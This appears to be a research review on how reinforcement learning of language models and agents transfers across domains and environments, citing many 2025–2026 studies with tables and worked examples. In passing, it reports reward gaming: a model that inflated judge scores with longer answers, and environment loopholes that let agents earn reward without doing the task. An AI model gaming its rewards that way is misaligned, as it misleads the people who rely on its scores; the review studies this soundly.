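If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get no correct answer in 85% of its groups of 16. It can therefore learn only from solutions it already sometimes produces.

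Because one reward applies to the whole answer, training also reinforces habits that accompany correct answers, such as writing at length or putting the result in a box. These habits can help or hurt performance on other tasks.

### Pretraining as the broad source

A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so it learns the game only from its training levels. A language model whose reinforcement learning covers only mathematics has already learned about law, medicine and most other subjects in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can therefore improve its answers in those subjects without teaching it anything about them.

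The breadth of pretraining may also explain why the variety of mathematics problems seems to matter less than the variety of levels did in CoinRun. Tan and colleagues trained on smaller sets of problems, repeating them to keep the total amount of training fixed. Repeating a set up to 25 times did not noticeably harm results on new mathematics problems, but repeating one 100 times led to overfitting.

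Many researchers hold that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this view. Other groups had raised the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen models with random or deliberately wrong rewards, and even by training on a single problem. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. The same methods worked much less well on other model families.

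Further evidence comes from pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $N$ tries. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@N for large $N$, and concluded that it had made the model more reliable without extending what it could solve. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

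Later results are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), whose lead author is a different Cheng, trained a Qwen model on mathematics and gave it 1,024 tries at each test problem. After training, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83% on a 2024 mathematics competition but rose from 77% to 83% on the 2025 edition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems, and most of these differences depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024 tries.

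The result on BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving boxes, is more substantial. The same Qwen model's coverage rose from 34 puzzles to 51. On one puzzle, a model from Google's Gemma family failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its original success rate could have been as high as 0.29%, so this doesn't prove that training created the ability. But an ability that appears less than once in 300 attempts is of little use to anyone using the model.

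Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's answers before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

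### Which domains gain?

If training mostly draws out existing abilities, a subject should benefit from training on other subjects only if pretraining covered it well. Results from Cheng, Hao and colleagues fit this prediction. They collected problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

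Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics, code and science. But they did not measure how much of each domain the models had seen, and the difficulty of the tests could explain part of the difference. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

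Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the mathematics problems from the same collection. Scores rose on four other mathematics tests but stayed nearly flat on science questions and on HumanEval, a test of simple programming. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement over code. Tan and colleagues used a collection that leaves out easy problems. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full range of mathematics problems, it scored 82.3% on HumanEval. When they used only the harder problems, it scored 73.1%, although it improved more at mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also reported each model's results from the point in training where its average across all domains was highest,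 which makes finding transfer more likely.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared each of 18 publicly available models with the model it was trained from. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

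Individual models differed widely from these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, and six improved outside it. Three models of different sizes, trained with the same method, changed by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points outside their training domain. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-intensive tests.

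In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen-based model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on mathematics also raised scores on code but lowered them on law, finance and medicine. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved mathematics but lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that looser kinds of reasoning include the skills that mathematics needs, and that subjects such as law and medicine have little in common.

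### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

The alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, while the other wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives some of the scores.

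| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics, but only reinforcement learning avoided large losses elsewhere. A survey of more than 20 existing models showed the same tendency. This is probably because reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already gives, so it needs to change the model less. Huan and colleagues found that the model's word probabilities and internal representations did shift less under reinforcement learning.

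Their measure of transfer overstates the benefits. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives great weight to tests where the base model did badly. The result for other reasoning tasks was about 80%, mostly because of one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the same base model scored 54.3 on this test. With that starting score, the measure would fall to about 14%.

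The October 2026 study also found that imitation generally did more damage than reinforcement learning. But its Qwen model scored higher on the science questions after imitation (56.1) than after reinforcement learning (47.3). The Gemma model, trained to imitate the same demonstrations, got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. The demonstrations came from a Qwen model, so they may have been closer to what the Qwen student would have written. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for imitation, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from imitation itself.

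### One set of problems, two models

The main experiment in the October 2026 study trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from the data set that Huan and colleagues used. Each model trained for 200 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every step.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
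| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

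On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, either Qwen or Gemma improved while the other got worse, though a few of these changes were under one point. Qwen gained an average of 3.4 points across all 14 tests, and Gemma gained 0.9. Both improved greatly on CoQA. Without it, Qwen gained an average of 0.5 points and Gemma lost 1.1.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the opposite movements with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics keeps the strategies that work there, in the proportions the base model already used, and suppresses the rest. The effect on a new task depends on which strategies the task needs and which the base model preferred. The invented percentages below show how often two models choose each strategy before training.

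| Strategy | Works in mathematics | Works on the new task | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate step by step | Yes | No | 20% | 10% |
| List the possible cases | Yes | Yes | 10% | 20% |
| Look in the passage | No | Yes | 60% | 10% |
| Guess | No | No | 10% | 60% |

After training, both models use only the first two strategies. The first model lists cases a third of the time, so its success on the new task falls from 70% to 33%. The second lists cases two-thirds of the time, so its success rises from 30% to 67%. The example assumes that the models always execute a strategy correctly and that their new preferences transfer fully to the new task. The theory is plausible, but the researchers examined actual strategies only in Qwen, so the theory's account of Gemma is untested.

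The experiment can't show that the model family caused the difference. The Qwen model had only been pretrained, whereas the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions. Gemma also gained far less in mathematics, so it had less improvement that could transfer to other tasks.

Even so, the result weakens any general claim that rests on one model family, and most of the evidence on transfer comes from Qwen. Training on mathematics improved planning in this Qwen model but not in this Gemma model. Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference when they repeated their mathematics training on a model from Meta's Llama family. Accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas it had fallen by 1.8 points in the Qwen-based model.

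Results can also differ for the same model. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training made Qwen3-14B-Base slightly better at following instructions and at spotting false statements. The October 2026 study trained the same model on problems from the same source and found that its scores on both fell by almost seven points. The two training runs clearly differed in other ways, since the first reached 55.7 on the 2024 competition and the second only 33.1.

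### Other reasons the studies disagree

Some apparent changes in ability are changes in how a model presents its answers. Hu and colleagues report that a Llama model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test, before training on finance and 1.3% afterwards. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Both versions must have given most answers in a form the scoring program could not read. The base Qwen model's two scores on ACPBench, 10.7 and 54.3, probably also reflect differences in prompting or scoring.

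Training that teaches a model to finish with a clear answer can therefore raise its scores in many subjects. This is useful, but it is not the same as reasoning better about medicine or planning. Habits learned in training can also do harm. In one tool-use example from the October 2026 study, the base model made one correct request and stopped. The trained model made the same request, then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so the scorer marked it wrong.

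Practice with the answer format may also account for some of the evidence that training adds new abilities. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains, and it scored 39% on logic-grid puzzles. Comparable models trained on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so even a randomly filled grid should sometimes earn points. The scores near zero therefore suggest that many answers were unreadable. The model trained on all six domains had practised the required format as well as the reasoning.

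Contamination is another possible cause. If the pretraining data included the test problems and their answers, a little further training may make the model recall them, which would look like a gain in reasoning. While cleaning their training data, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a weak Qwen model matched the listed answers to some problems more often than a strong one did. Those answers often seemed to be wrong, and the researchers suspect that the weak model had memorised them. Hu and colleagues removed overlaps between their own training problems and the tests, but this does not rule out overlap with the pretraining data.

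The studies also differ in what they count as another domain. Hu and colleagues count code as outside the domain of a model trained on mathematics, although code is the subject most likely to benefit. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more distant domain, writing, on the model that Huan and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. The model scored 1.2 on WritingBench, a test of creative and practical writing, compared with 7.2 for the standard instruction-trained Qwen model of the same size. It wrote poorly despite its broad gains on reasoning tests, but the paper did not test its base model, so the low score doesn't show that mathematics training harmed its writing.

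### Training on several domains at once

An obvious response is to train on more domains. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 problems from each of their six domains, it did about as well in every domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

It is less clear that the mixture helps with subjects it leaves out. They also trained two models on their full collection and tested them on instruction-following and LiveBench, a varied set of tasks, neither of which belonged to the six domains. The larger model beat two models of its size trained mainly on mathematics, though by only 0.2 points on instruction-following. On both tests, the smaller model scored slightly below one trained on a narrower range of science and mathematics.

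Adding a small number of programming problems to mathematics training can still change a model's performance on several kinds of task. In the October 2026 study, adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems used to train Qwen raised the model's score on the 2024 competition from 33.1 to 46.2 and its planning score from 66.1 to 72.1. Its scores for instruction-following and tool use, which mathematics training had already lowered, fell by another two to three points.

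Verifiable rewards don't suit writing or conversation, where no program can check the answer. Zeng and colleagues at Tencent used a second language model to score such answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and science, and another on a mixture of those subjects and everyday requests. The two did about equally well on mathematics and science. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model trained on the mixture scored 84.8 and the other 71.5. Training on everyday requests alone worked badly because the model learned to get higher scores by writing longer answers, and the researchers stopped the run early.

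The mixed model had practised requests similar to those in Arena-Hard, so its higher score is mainly evidence that including the target domain in training helps. It is also unclear whether the new requests or the new kind of reward raised the score. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tries to separate these two factors by varying the source of the prompts and the type of reward while keeping the training method fixed.

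Training on several domains also has drawbacks. *CARE-RL* (2026) warns that training on them together can make their objectives conflict, while training on them in turn can erode earlier abilities. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the next domain by how much the model is still learning from it and whether an update on it would also help the other domains in the mixture. This method accounts for transfer between the training domains, but not for transfer to subjects outside the mixture.

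## Do language-model agents trained in one environment work in another?

A language-model agent works in a loop. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which the agent uses a Linux command line. The agent reads a request, such as finding the errors in some log files and saving a summary. Each turn, it writes some reasoning and one command. The computer runs the command and returns the output, and the agent reads everything so far before its next turn. The attempt ends when the agent says it has finished or runs out of turns. Hidden tests then check the files, and the whole attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0.

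A new environment may require different background knowledge, format its observations differently, allow different actions, or give less helpful feedback after a mistake. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose five text environments that differ in these ways.

| Environment | Task | Permitted actions | Needs outside knowledge | Strict about invalid actions | Lists the valid actions |
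|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a request | Search, click | Yes | No | No |
| SearchQA | Answer questions with a search engine | Search, answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| TextCraft | Craft items as in Minecraft | Get, craft, check inventory | No | Yes | No |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores | 13, such as open, heat and slice | No | Yes | No |
| BabyAI | Find and move objects in a grid of rooms | 10, such as turn left and pick up | No | No | Yes |

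### One environment at a time

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time. They then tested each model in all five environments, averaging eight attempts at each test task. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, with scores in the training environment in bold.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
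|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7B model gained between 15 and 65 points in the environment it trained on, and an average of 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained between 18 and 79 points in its own environment and 3.3 in the others. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

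Most of the 7B model's average gain in environments it wasn't trained in came from BabyAI, where training in any of the other four environments raised the score by 6 to 13 points. Without BabyAI as a target, the average gain falls to about 1.7 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easier targets because they need little background knowledge. ALFWorld is harder, perhaps because it returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so the agent gets no information about what to try instead.

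In Xi and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 20 scores outside the training environment rose. All 12 fell in a similar experiment by Liu, Guan and colleagues on observation richness and planning complexity. The starting models may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' model had already learned skills from recorded play, which further training could weaken. Xi and colleagues used general-purpose models, which may have improved just from learning to act in turns.

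### Why BabyAI training harmed WebShop and SearchQA training helped

Training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. At every step, BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions, such as "go to red ball 1" or "pickup green key 1". Xi and colleagues conclude from the agent's behaviour that it came to rely on this list and planned less. WebShop provides no such list, and the agent failed to choose valid actions there.

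Further runs with the 7B model support the finding that training on BabyAI does harm. When the model trained on TextCraft and then on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. Adding BabyAI after ALFWorld lowered the score from 34.3 to 25.7, but the same training raised the 3B model's score from 15.3 to 28.4. Either training on BabyAI doesn't always make a model rely on the list, or the 3B model gained something else that outweighed this reliance. Researchers could test the explanation directly by hiding the list during some of the training and checking whether the harm disappears.

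The clearest success was transfer from SearchQA to WebShop. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than the 14.9 it gained on SearchQA itself. The 3B model gained 7.7 points on WebShop. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the model before training pastes the whole request into the shop's search bar, gets a page of irrelevant products and picks one from the wrong category. After training on SearchQA, it searches for the key details, finds them in the results and chooses the right product.

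WebShop and SearchQA both require an agent to search and to pick useful facts out of long results. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements, but transfer was weaker from WebShop to SearchQA, raising the score by only about two points in either model. Xi and colleagues also show an agent trained on ALFWorld failing at SearchQA because it keeps repeating nearly the same search. The agent trained on SearchQA makes its queries more specific after a failure, a habit that ALFWorld's household tasks would not have taught.

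### Training in sequence or on a mixture

Training in several environments should give an agent a broader range of source tasks. Xi and colleagues took the 7B model trained in each of five environments and trained it further in each of the other four, which made 20 two-environment sequences. The models forgot little of the first environment, where their scores fell by an average of two points. The largest drop was nine points, for the model trained in TextCraft and then in SearchQA.

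They also say that the model learned the second environment at least as well as a model trained only there. But in their detailed results, its score in the second environment was lower in 15 of the 20 sequences, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. For example, the model trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 when it trained on BabyAI alone.

Training in a second environment barely improved performance in environments the agent had not seen. Across 60 held-out scores, three per training sequence, the average gain over the starting model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment.

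The order of training also mattered in the held-out environments. Agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 16 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an easy environment to a hard one, but the same order led to scores 11 points lower on WebShop, so that explanation is incomplete.

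After training in all five environments one after another, the model ended up performing about as well as one trained on a random mixture of them. This shows that one model can hold all five skills, but it doesn't test transfer to a new environment, because both models trained in all five.

In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ALFWorld, WebShop, database queries, questions about a knowledge graph, and operating-system tasks. A 14B model trained on all five averaged 67.7%, almost equal to the 67.8% obtained by picking the best single-task model for each task. They then tested a 32B model trained on the same mixture on a benchmark outside it, which measures calls to software tools. Its success on multi-turn problems rose from 16.2% to 19.2%, and its overall score from 59.9% to 61.4%. They did not test the single-task models on this benchmark, so the gain can't be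 attributed to the mixture's breadth.

In their single-task results, transfer also varied with the target task. Three models trained on other tasks did slightly better on the operating-system tasks than the model trained on those tasks. On ALFWorld and the knowledge-graph questions, every model trained on a different task did worse than the starting model.

### Transfer between visual puzzles

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, ran a similar comparison with tasks shown as images. They trained a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, on one of six categories of puzzle at a time. In each category they held out two environments for testing. They summarised the value of a source $s$ by its *transfer breadth*,

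$$B(s) = \sum_t \max(0, \Delta_{s \to t})$$

where $\Delta_{s \to t}$ is the change in score on category $t$ after training on $s$. Training on geometry, for example, improved the score by 6.6 points on geometry, 5.9 on logic and 4.6 on cognition (tasks such as mental rotation). Its transfer breadth is therefore 17.1, the lowest of the six. Cognition had the highest, at 33.1.

The measure has two weaknesses. It leaves out losses, so geometry's total is not reduced even though training on geometry lowered scores on puzzles by 3.4 points, algorithmic tasks by 1.1 and graph problems by 0.3. It also counts improvement in the source's own category, which accounts for half of cognition's total. If each source's own category is excluded, cognition drops from first place to fifth, and geometry remains last. But that comparison is biased against cognition, because the other five sources' totals still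 include their gains on the cognition tests, which were generally large.

Meng and colleagues suggest that geometry is a poor source because its tasks are so alike. Many require finding one quantity, such as the area of a shape, which the model can estimate from the picture. The model then learns a "default strategy" of looking and answering, which fails on algorithmic tasks that require working through many steps. Geometry also had the fewest environments, eight compared with 23 for puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having similar tasks from the effect of having few of them.

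They give the same kind of explanation for a case where training on one game lowered the score on another. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. In 2048, each move slides every numbered tile on the board. Training on FrozenLake lowered the model's score on 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. They attribute the drop to cautious, local moves in a game that requires planning for the whole board. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment that changed the strategy and measured the effect.

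Training on any of the other three games raised the FrozenLake score from almost zero to between 26 and 45. Since such different games all produced large gains, the model may have first needed to learn something basic, such as how to give a usable answer.

### Transfer between negotiations

In *SocialRL*, a Microsoft Research project, an agent bargains with another agent. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4B model separately on each of six tasks. In Craigslist and Marketplace, a buyer and a seller agree on a price. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, two parties divide a set of items. In Job Interview, they negotiate five terms of employment, and in Calendar, they find a time for a meeting. The reward, from 0 to 1, measures how good the outcome is for the agent's side.

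Transfer was strongest between the two price negotiations. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. Training on Craigslist also gave the largest mean gain on the other five tasks, 0.050, but this came entirely from Marketplace and a small gain on CaSiNo. Training on Job Interview gave a mean gain of 0.026, spread over four tasks. Its many terms may help the agent learn to trade what it values little for what it values more, which is useful in several kinds of negotiation.

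An agent could become good at its training task without improving on the others. Training on Marketplace raised the agent's score there from 0.17 to 0.84, the largest improvement of all, but its average change on the other five tasks was 0.001. Training on Calendar was harmful, lowering the agent's score from 0.32 to 0.17 on Craigslist and from 0.48 to 0.31 on Job Interview.

Some of the transfer between the price negotiations probably came from imitation. Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach bargaining on Craigslist, because the model rarely tried an ambitious opening offer. Hua and colleagues therefore trained the Craigslist and Marketplace models on demonstrations first. Across the six tasks, the starting model averaged 0.39, a model trained only on Craigslist demonstrations averaged 0.46, and the finished Craigslist model averaged 0.47. Most of the finished model's average gain apparently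 came before reinforcement learning.

Hua and colleagues then used their transfer results to choose the order for training one model on all six tasks. They put Calendar first, so that later training could repair the damage it caused, and placed the two price negotiations next to each other. The final average score was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for an arbitrary order and 0.56 for one designed to be bad. In small interim tests, training on CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal also raised the Calendar score from 0.62 to 0.76 without further training on Calendar. Order mattered more here than in the five-environment sequences of Xi and colleagues, perhaps because these tasks interfere with one another more. Each comparison covers only two or three orders.

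### How developers generate and check environments

Five or six environments are a small training distribution compared with Procgen, where agents needed thousands of levels to close the generalisation gap. Developers have therefore looked for ways to produce many more environments.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*. Each pairs a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty with one that checks the answers. The model answers in a single turn and can't run code. Many environments use problems that are easier to set or check than to solve. For example, a program can choose a function, differentiate it and have the model integrate the result. When the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the environment adds a harder level. This keeps the problems at a difficulty the model can learn from with GRPO.

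Zeng and colleagues also tried having language models write the environments, but found the results unreliable without human help. The instructions could be ambiguous, the generator could produce invalid problems, and the checker could grade unusual answers incorrectly.

Other developers have automated the work and added more checks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an agent that built 1,827 environments, along with the tools, tasks and solutions for each. Another agent turned problem reports from the software site GitHub, paired with the code changes that fixed them, into tens of thousands of programming environments.

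In *Endless Terminals*, a language model writes a task description along with hidden details of the correct result. It then sets up a container, an isolated copy of a small computer system, and writes tests to confirm that the necessary files are there. If these tests fail, it has up to three rounds to repair the container. It then writes tests for success, which must fail before the agent acts. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times, and the system discards the task if every attempt fails. About half fail this last check, leaving 3,255 tasks.

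The last check removes impossible tasks, but it also removes any task too hard for o3. A task that o3 solved may still have a loophole that lets an agent earn the reward without doing the work. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek now has one agent remove traces of the solution from the environment before several others attempt the task. An inspecting agent then reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.

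Gandhi and colleagues trained three models on their tasks, then tested the models on new tasks from the same generator and on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people.

| Starting model | Generated tasks, before | Generated tasks, after | TerminalBench 2.0, before | TerminalBench 2.0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 53.3% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
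| Qwen3-8B, already trained on terminal work | 42.6% | 59.0% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

The 7B model gained 43 points on the generated tasks but only one point, or about one task, on TerminalBench. Both sets use the same kind of command line, so a familiar interface was not enough for much of the gain to transfer. TerminalBench is much harder and includes specialised subjects such as code-breaking and bioinformatics. The best model got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% of its failures there.

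Gandhi and colleagues conclude that simple reinforcement learning works "when environments scale", but they did not vary the number of tasks, so their experiment can't show how much that number contributed. In the debate over environment scaling, their approach counts mostly as adding new tasks under the same rules.

### Does the number of environments matter?

RLVE provides the best-controlled evidence that training language models in more environments improves their performance in new ones. Zeng and colleagues trained models in 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with the same training procedure each time, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments. All four models they tried scored higher on these problems when trained in more environments. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because even a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

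Each larger set of training environments contained the smaller ones, so the scores for one and four environments depend on which ones happened to be chosen. The held-out environments came from the same designers as the training environments and had the same single-turn format. The result therefore shows that training on more environments helps with new kinds of reasoning problem, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent can cope with new actions or feedback.

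A separate comparison suggests that training on the collection also helps somewhat on tasks outside it. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5B model that had stopped improving on a varied set of about 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six standard tests of mathematics, code and logic rose by 3.4 points. Further training on the old problems raised the average by 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing time. The new training also adjusted the difficulty of the problems as the model improved, so the number of environments may not explain the whole gain.

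Among agents that act over many turns, *Terminal-Universe* (2026) has the closest equivalent. Its original data set had 17,558 terminal environments, each with one request and one solution from a stronger model. The researchers doubled the data in three ways, then trained a model to imitate the solutions. The original data gave a score of 53.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Adding new environments raised it to 56.0, compared with 53.8 for adding second requests in the same environments and 53.9 for adding second solutions. The comparison is well designed, but the advantage of about two points for new environments over the other two methods is smaller than the reported spread of 2.4 to 4.1 points around each score. The training also used only imitation, so the effect under reinforcement learning could differ.

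Studies with larger increases leave more room for other explanations. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The score rose steeply up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. Some of this increase is the effect of training at all, and the curve alone can't show how much came from additional data.

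*EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models of three sizes improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the second increase added only 10 environments, while the first added 25. The smaller sets presumably also had fewer tasks.

The content of the training environments can matter even when the number of recorded attempts stays the same. *CompoWorld* (2026) compares 1,000 recorded attempts in single environments with 1,000 in environments composed from several others. Models trained to imitate the composed set did better in all four comparisons. On a test of office automation, they scored 33.3, compared with 12.8 for models trained on the single-environment set. On two of the tests, training on the single environments left the model slightly worse than before. The composed tasks were also more complex,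 so the improvement may come as much from the added complexity as from combining environments.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding environments does not always help. They trained agents on increasing numbers of visual environments, up to 200, with a fixed total computing budget, and performance went up and down as the number grew. To find out why, they made image and text versions of the same set of environments. For each version, they compared one model trained on the whole set with separate models each trained on one environment. The shared model's average score was 1.3% lower than that of the separate models with text, and 10.7% lower with images.

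The rules of the tasks were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the larger loss with images. But the comparison measures how well one model learns its training environments, and a model can lose some skill there while improving on new ones. Zhu and colleagues also selected a subset of 30 environments from the 200. Together, these 30 required all 72 core abilities the team had identified, and the team avoided pairs whose training pushed the model's weights in opposing directions. Agents trained on this subset could outperform those trained on all 200.

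## When does narrower training do better?

When tasks share network weights, an update that improves performance on one task can reduce it on another. Training on many tasks can also emphasize one of them too much, reward excessive caution, or hide useful patterns in noise.

### Conflicting gradients

Suppose a network has only two weights and trains on tasks A and B. At some point in training, the gradient of A's return is $g_A = (3, 1)$ and the gradient of B's is $g_B = (-2, 1)$. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well they agree:

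$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{|g_A|\,|g_B|} = \frac{-6 + 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx -0.71$$

A negative value means that the tasks conflict. *GTA* (2025), a method for training text classifiers, uses the same test to detect conflict between imitation and reinforcement learning.

For a small step, the change in a task's return is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step. Training on each task alone, with a step of 0.01 times its own gradient, would raise A's return by 0.10 and B's by 0.05. Adding the two gradients gives a step of $0.01 \times (1, 2)$, which raises A's return by only 0.05 and leaves B's unchanged.

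Gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In this example, A's gradient becomes $(1, 2)$ and B's becomes $(-0.5, 1.5)$. When the two are added, A still gains 0.05 and B now gains 0.025. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies the method separately to each module of a language model trained on mathematics, chat and instruction-following. It reports consistently better results than training without surgery.

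Conflict between tasks may be a smaller problem in reinforcement learning than in imitation. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) attributes this partly to how GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. Subtracting the average cancels much of what the answers have in common, so less remains that could conflict with another task.

### Unequal rewards

If the designer multiplies A's rewards by ten, neither task changes, but A's gradient becomes $(30, 10)$ and the sum becomes $(28, 11)$, which points almost entirely in A's direction. A step of 0.001 times this sum now improves A by 0.095 in its original units but worsens B by 0.045.

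One remedy is to rescale each task's learning targets as training proceeds. In 2018, DeepMind researchers did this with a method called PopArt and trained the first single network to exceed median human performance across 57 Atari games.

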